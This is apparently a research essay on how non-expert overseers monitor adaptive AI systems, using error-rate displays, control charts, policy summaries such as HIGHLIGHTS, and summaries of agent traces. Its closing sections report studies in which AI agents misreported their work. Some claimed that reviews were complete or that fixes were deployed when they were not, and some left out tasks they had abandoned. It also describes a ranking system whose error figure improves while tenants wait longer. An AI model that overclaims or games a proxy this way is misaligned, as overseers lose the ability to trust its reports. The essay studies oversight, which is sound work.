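Dodge and colleagues processed their model's data to reduce racial bias, which changed the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means no effect. Accuracy rose only from 67.1 to 67.6 per cent. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would have had little reason to suspect that the models treated race so differently.

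A breakdown by group solves the problem only if the designer chooses the right groups. Suppose the 100 affected tenants all write in a second language and are spread evenly across ten estates with 100 requests each. Every estate would still have an error rate of about 4 per cent. Estates with equal error rates can also suffer unequal harm, because one estate's errors may all be delays while another's all move tenants up the list. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), the unbiased condition showed people very similar error rates for each demographic group. A similar table in the housing office would look just as reassuring whether the errors delayed tenants or moved them up the list.

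A longer table also contains more false leads. If the true error rate is 4 per cent on all ten estates, there is still a 39 per cent chance that at least one will show 8 per cent or more. A clerk who investigated every such result would often find only random variation.

People can judge the same breakdown differently depending on which part they see. Suppose one estate sends 100 requests and another sends 300, and the system marks a quarter of each as urgent. The urgent list has 25 requests from the small estate and 75 from the large one, so the small estate looks neglected. The non-urgent list has 75 and 225, so the large estate looks neglected. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found this kind of reversal in American, Asian and European samples, whether or not the decision-maker had discriminated. They explain that people expect groups to be equally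 represented in whatever they are shown, and overlook what they could infer about the rest. Showing the rate for each estate, 25 per cent in both cases, would make the relevant comparison explicit.

People may also notice unequal treatment and accept it. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, asked 1,326 people in the United States to choose between pairs of investment models, 48 times each. One model in each pair gave men and women the same return, and the other favoured one gender but earned more on average. Participants saw the returns for men and women and had to work out the average and the gap themselves. They chose the fair model 49.8 per cent of the time when the returns appeared as text and 34.8 per cent with bar charts, possibly because numbers make it easier to calculate a difference, while bars draw attention to the largest value.

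The advantage of text disappeared in a second experiment with 410 people, eight wordings and four chart styles. Participants chose the fair model 41 per cent of the time with text and 43 per cent with charts. The paper reports this small reversal as highly significant, but the test greatly overstates the evidence because it counted thousands of resampled data sets as separate observations. It is still unclear whether a council should use text or bar charts.

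An investor can knowingly accept bias in return for more money, so neither choice in these experiments was an error. Self-interest strongly affected the choice. Among participants investing for themselves, 17 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women chose the fair model when the biased one favoured their own gender, compared with 50 and 69 per cent when it disadvantaged their gender. Gaba and colleagues also found that people avoided a model labelled as biased even when it was the fairer of the two. A warning label on the clerk's screen could therefore outweigh the figures beside it.

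Jakob and colleagues measured how well people detect bias, using human pay decisions rather than AI outputs. In their main task, participants learned a rule for who deserved a pay rise, then saw individual employees' names, portraits, performance scores and outcomes, and flagged decisions that might be biased. A decision counted as a signal if it broke the rule. Across the studies that tested this, whether a decision was harmful had a small effect on sensitivity (how well participants told signals from other decisions) and a large effect on the criterion (how readily they flagged a decision). Participants were more likely to suspect discrimination when an employee was denied a rise than when an employee was granted one. Expectations about who is usually discriminated against also shifted the criterion. A clerk who reviewed cases one by one might likewise flag undeserved delays and overlook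 undeserved priority, although a biased ranking produces both.

### How many recent cases to count

A rate on a live display usually covers a *window* of recent cases, such as the last 50 or 200 visited jobs. Even when the system's true error rate is constant, the displayed rate moves up and down by chance. The standard deviation of that movement is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true error rate and n is the number of cases. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points over 200 cases and 3.1 over 50. A rise from 4 to 6 per cent over 200 jobs means four extra errors, which chance often produces. Over 1,000 jobs it means 20 extra errors, which would be hard to dismiss.

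Averaging over a longer window reduces noise, but the displayed rate responds more slowly to change because older cases remain in the average. Suppose a clerk acts whenever the display reaches 8 per cent, and the true rate suddenly doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. The expected displayed rate reaches 8 per cent only when 60 per cent of the cases in the window come from after the change, which takes longer with a longer window.

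| Chance that the display shows 8% or more | Last 50 cases | Last 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| True rate still 5% | 24% | 4% |
| 50 cases after the true rate doubles | 75% | 19% |
| 200 cases after the true rate doubles | 75% | 86% |

With the short window, the clerk would have reason to act almost a quarter of the time even when the system was working properly, but with the long one, the clerk would probably miss the change at first. If crews visit 40 jobs a day, the 200-case window takes five working days to fill with jobs done after an update, and by then the system is due to update again. For a group that makes up a tenth of requests, collecting 200 cases would take ten weeks and cover about ten versions of the ranking.

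Overlapping windows can also make one unlucky day look like a lasting problem. Today's 200-case figure shares 160 jobs with yesterday's, so a single batch of errors can keep the rate high all week. A clerk who sees five high readings may count them as five pieces of evidence. The formula also understates how much the displayed rate varies, because it assumes that errors occur independently, while a wet week or a careless crew produces them in clusters.

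A display could show both windows side by side, the short one for catching sudden failures and the long one for checking smaller changes. The clerk would still need to know roughly how much movement is normal.

### Reference ranges and uncertainty

A display can show a reference range or a confidence interval alongside its figures. A *reference range* covers the readings that a sound system would normally produce. A *confidence interval* covers the true rates reasonably compatible with the current reading. If the display shows 10 per cent over 50 jobs, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 21 per cent, so a true rate of 5 per cent remains plausible. Over 200 jobs, the interval runs from about 7 to 15 per cent, and 5 per cent is no longer plausible.

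Hospitals use a type of reference range called a *control chart*, which has a centre line for the average and control lines on either side, often three standard deviations away. Points between the control lines are probably ordinary variation, while points outside them are more likely to have a specific cause that an investigation could find. *The Use of Control Charts by Lay-people and Hospital decision-makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) tested whether the lines help people decide when to investigate. Participants saw 12 months of emergency waiting times at an imaginary hospital, with or without control lines. They identified which months, if any, were outliers, then decided whether to investigate the last month.

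| Correct answers | With control lines | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 170 students: identifying outliers or their absence | 64% | 13% |
| 170 students: whether to investigate | 56% | 48% |
| 47 hospital decision-makers: identifying outliers or their absence | 63% | 4% |
| 47 hospital decision-makers: whether to investigate | 68% | 39% |

The students were much better at spotting outliers with the lines, but their decisions improved only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount, even though they had been warned that investigations were costly and that they should not investigate chance variation. A test of comprehension alone would have overstated how much the lines helped their decisions. Two-thirds of the students had taken a statistics course, so people with less training might find the charts harder.

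The hospital decision-makers appeared to use the lines when deciding, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports a p-value below 0.001 for their choices, but the percentages correspond to about 16 of 24 people with the lines and 9 of 23 without. The same test on those counts, with each answer scored as right or not, gives a p-value of about 0.08. Participants had also just answered a question about what the chart recommended, which may have prompted them to follow it. The study scored charts with and without an outlier in the last month together, so readers cannot separate hits from false alarms in either group.

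For comparisons between groups, the equivalent is a *funnel chart*, whose control lines are further apart for small groups than for large ones. In the ten-estate example, lines at three standard deviations would reduce the chance of a false lead from 39 to about 7 per cent. When students compared 15 hospitals, 51 per cent identified the outlier on a funnel chart and 1 per cent on a ranked table. But the funnel chart did not help them choose the hospital likely to see them sooner (43 per cent chose correctly with the chart and 49 per cent with the table).

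Schmidtke and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Marshall and colleagues (2004), in which hospital board members saw death rates as either funnel charts or ranked tables. Those who saw funnel charts recommended fewer investigations. On one of the three data sets, they recommended an average of 1.0, compared with 4.5 among those who saw tables. The funnel charts may have helped them recognise noise, or merely made them more reluctant to act. In a later field trial, hospital wards that received control charts of their own infections over several months reduced infections more than other wards did, but the difference was not significant. Staff may have shared what they learned with the comparison wards.

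The choice between lines at two and at three standard deviations, like the clerk's criterion, should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The baseline also matters. If the clerk's error rate rose by 0.1 points a week, a range recalculated from the previous ten weeks would rise with it. The centre of the range would stay only about half a point below the current rate, so the rate might rise for a year without ever leaving the range. A fixed baseline from a period when the system worked well would make the rise easier to see.

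It may be unclear who gets to set the standard behind a reference range for fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical hiring system whose provider specifies minimum selection rates for minority groups, and raises the question of whether the employer's overseer must accept that standard. If the overseer may apply a different one, a selection rate within the provider's range is not enough to establish that the system is fair.

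### How people respond to accuracy figures

Even a poor accuracy figure can make a system seem more trustworthy. In a study of deception detection, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted the machine's predictions more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50 per cent, than when they saw none. Adding an explanation of how many predictions out of a given number would be right largely removed the effect of the 50 per cent figure. For a non-expert overseer, "10 of the last 200 jobs were wrong" may therefore be better than "95 per cent accurate", and it also shows how many jobs the figure is based on.

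People respond to accuracy when the differences are large. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), their trust followed the accuracy of three classifiers, labelled 0.97, 0.76 and 0.03, more closely than the quality of the explanations. The clerk has to notice much smaller differences. Experience can also weaken the effect of a stated figure. According to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), Yin and colleagues found that people initially trusted a system more if its stated accuracy was high, but this effect shrank when the system performed worse in practice.

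Showing people the outcome of each case may not teach them when to follow the system. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 participants in two online experiments predicted whether couples would want a second date after speed dating, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Some were shown the true outcome after each revised prediction, but no running error rate. This feedback increased their reliance on the AI more than explanations did, but improved their predictions only modestly. Some participants moved beyond the AI's advice and others moved in the opposite direction, especially after trusting it on a case where their own prediction had been closer. These reactions to individual outcomes made them less able to benefit from a system that generally predicted better than they did.

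In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 participants watched an image-recognition system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant over several rounds, and some of them also corrected its detections. The direction of change had no detectable effect on trust. Among those who made corrections, people who saw accuracy rise were more likely to agree that the system was updating correctly than people who saw it stay constant. Those who saw it fall did not differ significantly from either group. People may therefore not become suspicious of a system even after watching its accuracy fall, though the study measured their opinions, not whether they would intervene.

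None of these experiments scored when untrained overseers stepped in while watching a live aggregate display of an AI system. The control-chart study came closest to testing that decision, but its charts were static and participants judged only one or two of them over time. The image-recognition study had a changing system but didn't score any decision to stop or correct it. Together, the studies give reason to expect that a clearer chart will help the clerk recognise an unusual reading, but much less reason to expect that the clerk will then respond correctly.

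### When the figure improves and the outcome worsens

The error rate is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what the council cares about, which is that urgent repairs happen first. So far, a lower error rate has meant a better ranking, but learning in an adaptive system can improve the proxy while making the outcome worse.

The error rate on the clerk's display counts only jobs that crews have visited. Suppose crews visit 200 jobs in a week. The system misjudges 2.5 per cent of the 160 ordinary jobs and 15 per cent of the 40 damp cases, which makes ten errors, or 5 per cent overall. After relearning, the system ranks damp so low that crews never reach it. They visit 200 ordinary jobs instead, the system misjudges five, and the displayed rate falls to 2.5 per cent. The rate has halved although the system is no better at judging any kind of repair, and tenants with damp are waiting indefinitely.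 Because the system relearns from closed jobs, it also stops receiving the evidence that could correct its ranking of damp.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because if an update is judged by how often crews agree with the ranking, a version that leaves difficult jobs unvisited will score well. The displayed rate can also fall because crews become less critical. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* describes research in which non-expert annotators often accepted incorrect image labels, which made systems seem more accurate than they were. The same could happen with repairs if crews see the system's grade before recording their own.

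In the diesel emissions scandal, manufacturers deliberately created the same gap between measurement and outcome. Biewer and colleagues explain that regulators checked cars with a single, precisely defined laboratory test, so manufacturers could program cars to recognise the test and turn off emission cleaning outside those conditions. The proposed remedy is to also test cars under conditions close to the standard ones and to limit how far the emissions may differ.

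The council could also check jobs that the normal figure leaves out, by sending crews to ten randomly chosen requests from the bottom of the list each week. If 30 per cent of the requests at the bottom were ranked too low, the crews would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first week. If only 5 per cent were, the chance would be 40 per cent, so the clerk would need to combine several weeks of checks before being reassured that none had turned up.

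## Summaries made of selected examples of behaviour

Unlike an error rate, a display of how the system acts in a few chosen situations can show the clerk what it does with a gas leak. Researchers have developed this kind of summary mainly for agents that learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. The program learns a *policy*, a rule for picking an action in each situation. Even a simple game has too many situations for anyone to check them all, so the designer needs a method for choosing which ones to show.

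### Critical states

Suppose the repair system were such an agent. A *state* is the situation in which it must choose, here a tenant's request and the current queue. An *action* is one of its options, such as sending a crew today, this week or this month. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from then on if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as usual. The agent learns its Q-values from experience, so they are estimates and may be wrong.

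In most states, the choice of action makes little difference to the outcome. A car on an empty motorway can speed up or slow down slightly, but a car has to brake if the one in front brakes hard. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people what an agent does in *critical states*, where the choice of action matters a lot, and gives two ways to find them.

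One definition uses the probability π(a | s) with which the policy picks each action. The *entropy* of these probabilities measures how random the choice is:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) × log₂ π(a | s)

A state is critical if H(s), the entropy of the agent's choice of action in that state, is below some threshold. If the repair agent sends a crew today 98 per cent of the time and picks each of the other two options 1 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.16 bits. If it picks all three equally often, the entropy is 1.58 bits. This test works only if the agent acts randomly when the choice doesn't matter. Many agents always pick the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a method that also rewards randomness.

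The other definition compares the best action with the average one. A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

is above some threshold, meaning that an agent acting at random would do much worse than one acting well. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment.

Critical states are meant to help an overseer decide when to take control. If the overseer doesn't consider a state critical, they don't need to step in. If both the overseer and the policy treat it as critical, and the overseer has seen the policy act correctly in similar states, the overseer can leave it alone. The overseer should take control when a state is critical but the policy doesn't treat it as critical. To spot such states, the overseer must know the task and notice what is missing from the examples.

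### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the best action with the worst. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Their algorithm watches the agent in simulation and keeps a short list of clips:

1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state.
2. If the list still has room, it adds the state. If the list is full, it adds the state only if it is more important than the least important one on the list, which it then removes.
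3. It saves a clip of what happened just before and after the state, so that viewers can follow the action.
4. It waits a set number of steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.

In the experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, including the ten after the important state.

Suppose three repair requests arrive in the order below, and the list has room for two. For simplicity, each request is its own clip.

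| Request | Q: today | Q: this week | Q: this month | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pouring through a ceiling | 50 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 50 |
| Squeaky door | 28 | 30 | 29 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow leak above a fuse box | 60 | 57 | 0 | 21 | 60 |

The ceiling and the door fill the list. The fuse-box leak then arrives with an importance of 60, higher than the door's 2, so it replaces the door and the clerk sees two leaks.

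The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares a new state with the most similar one on the list instead of the least important one. The fuse-box leak is most similar to the ceiling leak and has a higher importance score (60 versus 50), so it replaces the ceiling leak. The clerk now sees a leak and a door, so the summary covers more kinds of request but no longer includes the flood.

The choice of formula matters too. By Huang and colleagues' measure, the ceiling scores 33 and the fuse box 21, so the diversity variant would keep the ceiling. The best-minus-worst measure depends heavily on the worst option, even if the agent would never choose it. If the system could also close a request without a visit, and that option had a value of 0 for the door, the door's importance would rise from 2 to 30. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness.

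The tests of these summaries used Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Three agents with different amounts of training averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 online workers watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading when the weakest agent faced the strongest, possibly because the strongest took more risks early on.

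A second experiment with 48 workers compared the two versions of the algorithm. The diversity variant roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct choice for the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, those comparing the middle agent with the strongest did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Neither experiment required participants to intervene. Choosing between agents before use is more like the council's decision about which system to buy than the clerk's job.

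Later work added other ways of choosing clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for the set that is most varied overall, based on, for example, how different the states look or how far apart in time they occurred. It also reports that viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of a clip was supposed to be interesting, which is a serious problem in a fast-moving task.

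### Taking control in Pong

Huang and colleagues asked people when they would take control. Their first study used Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The 72 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each first judged whether the next move was critical in six game situations. They agreed that it was critical in only two, both with the ball about to reach the paddle.

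Participants then learned about a policy in one of six ways. One group read only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases". The others saw one of five sets of critical states, which the researchers had put together by hand so that each contained at most one error:

- a correct set;
- a set with a critical state missing;
- a set that wrongly included a state of slight importance;
- a set that wrongly included a state of no importance;
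- a set in which the policy made the wrong move in a critical state.

Finally, participants looked at the six situations again and said whether they would take control in each.

In every group, people mostly took control in the two critical situations and left the policy alone in the rest. But almost half of those who had seen the correct set took control in a critical situation even though they had seen the policy handle a similar one. By the study's standard, these were false alarms. People who had read only the 95 per cent figure tended to take control even more often, so the examples may have reduced needless interventions, though many remained.

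An overseer could reasonably be cautious after seeing one or two examples, and the paper mentions no penalty for a needless takeover. The exact proportion is also very uncertain because each group had about 12 people. Five takeovers out of 12, for example, would be consistent with a true rate from 15 to 72 per cent.

Seeing a wrong move had the clearest effect. It lowered participants' trust and made them take control more often in one of the critical situations, but also in a third situation that was only weakly critical. They may have become warier of the policy in general, without getting better at telling where it would fail.

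A missing critical state was harder to notice and didn't significantly lower trust. Participants who saw the set without that state should have taken control in the situation that resembled it, but not in the other critical situation. The paper reports only a weak tendency to take control more often, and no evidence that participants could tell the two situations apart.

The study scored interventions only as answers about still images. No policy was playing, nothing changed during use, and participants did not have to act before the ball went past.

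### Trained driving policies

Huang and colleagues' second study used neural networks that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. Policy A, trained for 10,000 rounds, crashed once every 700 time steps on average, and Policy B, trained for 3,000, crashed once every 640. Their crash rates were similar partly because the car could only steer and some crashes were unavoidable, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle.

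To choose examples, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical 10 per cent of states. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical one from each group. In two of B's examples, the policy treated an unimportant state as critical, while all of A's examples looked reasonable.

The 60 online workers saw either these critical states, random states or a one-minute recording. Each participant judged both policies and rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

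Only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more willing to take control from policy B than from policy A. These participants were also less willing than the other groups to take control from either policy. Their trust ratings were higher for A, but not significantly, so a trust survey alone could have missed the effect on their takeover decisions.

The result is promising because the crash rates alone would have given people little reason to prefer A. But the main test combined all seven critical situations, so it shows only that participants were warier of the worse policy, not that they would have taken control in the particular situations where it fails. The statistical test also appears to treat each person's seven answers about a policy as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. As in the Pong study, participants knew what good play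 looked like and answered hypothetical questions about a policy that didn't change.

### How people generalise from examples

An overseer who has seen only selected examples must guess what the system will do in other cases. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied two ways of guessing. In *imitation learning*, a person looks for a similar example and expects the same action. A clerk might think, "This damp report looks like the one that went to the top of the list." In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the person infers the agent's goal and predicts the action that would serve it. The clerk might then think, "The system seems to prefer quick jobs, so this one will wait."

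A designer can choose examples to suit either kind of reader by building a computer model of that reader and searching for the k examples from which the model best reconstructs the policy. For a reader who looks for similar cases, the algorithm adds one example at a time, always the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states. For a reader who infers goals, it chooses short sequences of actions that rule out as many mistaken ideas about the agent's goal as possible. In simulations, summaries generally worked best when the same reader model was used to choose the examples and to reconstruct the policy.

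Results with people were mixed. Lage and colleagues asked 147 online workers to predict an agent's actions in nine new states. Some saw an agent choosing drug treatments in an HIV simulation, with disguised names for the disease and drugs. Others saw an agent moving across a grid of coloured tiles.

| Correct predictions | Examples for comparing cases | Examples for inferring goals | Random guessing |
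|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the treatment task, 78 per cent of participants said they had compared cases, and only one described inferring a goal. The summary that matched the case-comparison approach helped. In the grid task, 27 per cent described inferring a goal, 15 per cent described comparing cases, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made no difference there, even among people who inferred goals.

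How people read the examples seemed to matter more in the grid task. Participants who said they had inferred the agent's goal got 66 per cent of their predictions right, compared with 27 per cent for those who said they had compared cases. But participants explained their reasoning afterwards, and those who had understood the agent may have found it easier to describe its goal. Some also thought that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that it navigated only by colour.

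Matching a summary to its reader can therefore help, but designers would first have to find out how overseers interpret examples in that task. The study scored people's predictions but not their interventions. Even in the better treatment group, most predictions were wrong, which makes them a weak basis for deciding in advance when to take control.

### Written summaries compared with video

A written summary can do some of the generalising for the reader. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes SySLLM, a method that turns an agent's behaviour into text in three stages. Captioning software first describes each observation and action in words, such as "the agent is facing a locked door" and "move forward". A large language model then reads these captions, usually from 50 complete runs, and writes several summaries of the agent's general behaviour. Finally, SySLLM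 compares the summaries' meanings numerically and picks one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual. If the captions are too long for the model, the model summarises them in parts and then summarises those summaries.

To check accuracy, graduate students with experience of training such agents watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 84 per cent of these experts' points. The experts also judged whether SySLLM's points were correct, and those points scored 84 per cent. Both scores include half credit for partial matches. All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls. Some unsupported points could still have been true, since the experts had seen far less of the agents' behaviour than the language model was given.

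The user study in the project's first paper, *SySLLM* (2025), by Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, compared written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of agents trying to unlock a door. Of the 192 participants, 75.5 per cent preferred the text. They then used one of the two formats to identify the right agent among three short recordings. Neither format produced significantly more correct answers on any of the three questions, and the small differences didn't consistently favour either one (the odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39). On the third question, though, participants who had read the text were significantly more confident.

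Several participants liked that the text explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. It had no access to the agent's Q-values or the workings of its network, so any reasons in the text were the model's interpretation. The clerk could easily mistake "the system prefers quick jobs" for a fact about the system's design.

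The study measured preference and identification, not intervention. It used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Newer models might write more accurate summaries, but we still wouldn't know whether people who read them would step in at the right time.

### Summaries of several agents

When several agents work together, clips of each one may not show how they cooperate. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the behaviour of teams of robots that act separately, each seeing only its own surroundings. Their method produces a diagram of the tasks in one run, each labelled with the robots that did it. An arrow connects two tasks only if the records show which came first.

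Repair crews could have such a diagram too. If crew A turns off the water and then works with crew B to replace a boiler, an arrow leads from the first task to the second, and the boiler task is labelled with both crews' names. If crew C mends a window in the meantime, no arrow connects that task to the other two, because its place in the order is unknown.

In a study, 20 participants recruited through university mailing lists answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with a display built from these diagrams, compared with 3.1 with separate flowcharts for each robot. The questions covered which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. Participants rated the new display slightly higher for completeness, but not significantly higher on six other measures, including understanding and trust. Ratings alone would be a poor way to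 choose between displays, since these participants did better with a display they didn't clearly prefer, and SySLLM's readers strongly preferred the text even though they did not do detectably better with it.

The study didn't score interventions either. A single diagram can also leave out a lot. In the largest search-and-rescue simulation, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. The user study's display showed the three most frequent plans. Three diagrams would cover only 3 per cent of those 100 runs, although many of the diagrams had a similar structure.

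### Striking situations and ordinary performance

The main objection to selected examples is that a few striking situations can misrepresent how well a system normally works. Suppose the repair system handles 1,000 requests, ten of them emergencies. It ranks all ten correctly but misranks 80 of the others. A display of the five most important decisions would probably show five emergencies and no mistakes, although the error rate is 8 per cent. If the system misranked only one request, an emergency, a display that included that emergency would show one mistake in five, although the error rate is only 0.1 per cent.

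Amir and Amir note that viewers may give single events too much or too little weight, and recommend showing how likely each situation is. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents can behave alike in the most important states even if their overall abilities differ greatly. It proposes showing situations where the two agents would act differently, which could also help an overseer compare a system before and after an update.

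The Pac-Man experiments are some evidence against the objection. Participants were better at identifying the higher-scoring agent when they saw important moments than when they saw random clips, even though random clips represent ordinary play better. But much of the score in Pac-Man depends on those moments, when the player escapes a ghost or eats one. In housing repairs, much of the harm could come from hundreds of small delays that never look important.

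Showing random cases instead, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) did for its comparison summaries, wouldn't solve the problem with so few examples. If the system made mistakes on 8 per cent of requests, five random requests would contain no mistakes about 66 per cent of the time. The clerk needs the error rate to judge ordinary performance and the examples to see how the system handles emergencies. Labelling each example with its frequency, such as "about 1 request in 100", would help the clerk relate the examples to the error rate. None of these studies tested whether people intervene better with that combination.

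A more serious problem is that HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own Q-values to judge which states are important. If the repair system wrongly learns that damp can always wait, its Q-values for damp will be almost the same for every action. HIGHLIGHTS will leave damp out as unimportant, just when the clerk most needs to see it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to recognise important states, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that generate new situations or vary an agent's starting conditions, so a designer doesn't have to rely on what the agent happened to encounter. The council could also write a fixed list of test requests, including reports of damp, and show what the system does with each after every update.

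Any set of examples can also go out of date. Amir and Amir made their summaries after training had finished, so the clips showed the agents' final behaviour. Their algorithm can run while an agent is still learning, but it removes a clip only when a more important one takes its place. If the council left it running across weekly updates without clearing the saved clips, an update could change how the system ranks floods while the clerk still saw last month's version handling one correctly.

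## Written summaries of an AI agent's work

SySLLM's summaries describe an agent's habits over many runs. An agent built on a large language model can also summarize a single job it has just finished. Such an agent chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours. The overseer may read only the summary before accepting the work.

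### From trace to final report

An AI agent's *trace* is the record of its steps and its stated reasons for them. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that can browse the web, handle files and run code, the trace contains the user's request, the plan, regular screenshots and a line of text for every action. The software condenses this into a short summary of each group of actions and, at the end, a "final answer" that gives the result and outlines how the agent reached it.

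Suppose the housing clerk asks an agent to list every report of damp that has waited more than four weeks. The agent plans to search the repairs database, filter the results by date, remove duplicates and write the list. The database search fails, so the agent revises its plan and uses a spreadsheet that a colleague exported last Friday. The trace has 80 steps, but the clerk sees four completed steps and one sentence: "Found all 46 overdue damp reports and removed duplicates."

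Replanning makes the agent an adaptive system, even though the language model inside it stays the same. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, describe how this works when a coordinating agent, the *orchestrator*, directs several specialised ones:

1. The orchestrator breaks the job into a sequence of actions.
2. It gives each action to a suitable agent, such as one that searches the web or one that reads files.
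3. It checks whether the job is complete, has stalled or is going round in circles.
4. It then delivers the result, revises the plan or calls another agent.

The progress check is itself a language model's judgement and can be wrong. A change of plan can also be the most important event in a trace but take up very little of it. For example, the clerk's agent switched to the spreadsheet in one step out of 80.

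### How a summary loses an error

The clerk's list could be wrong in ways the final report would not reveal. If the spreadsheet lacks this week's updates, the agent wrote "all" because it wrongly assumed the spreadsheet was complete. The agent may have searched for "damp" but not "mould", and the report doesn't mention searches the agent didn't run. Or it may have filtered by the date of the last update and dropped a tenant who phoned yesterday to complain, though "filtered by date" would still look like a sensible step in the report.

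An agent's mistaken assumptions often end up in its report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from real programming sessions with the traces behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37 per cent). The paper also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69 per cent of those overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check that passed was for the previous version of the software.

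Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to compare the report with the original request. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 12 language models review sets of files in 1,140 runs. The instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68 per cent of runs. In 53 per cent of the reports on those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed that the review was complete, and in another 28 per cent it didn't mention the gap.

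The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file failed to report 32 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent for agents that falsely claimed a complete review and 77 per cent for agents that admitted their review was incomplete. The last group's readers, however, knew that someone had to look further. The five review tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

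Agents can also misreport everyday tasks. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent that ran out of quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. Another agent, working in Spotify, made the additions the user requested but abandoned the removals, and reported only the additions. A user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that one of 15 files had never changed, although the agent had reported changing it.

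A long, orderly list of steps can also make a failed job look successful, to people as well as to language models. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), language models that judged other agents' work took longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when the agents had read data but changed nothing.

### Errors that survived human review

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. In the first, participants ran three jobs at once: adding a pizza to an online basket, saving a recipe site's tuna appetisers to a file, and calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could watch the agent browse, edit its plan, approve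 certain actions and take over the browser, so this study came closest to live oversight.

Of the 31 finished attempts, 16 had a wrong result: one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium. The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

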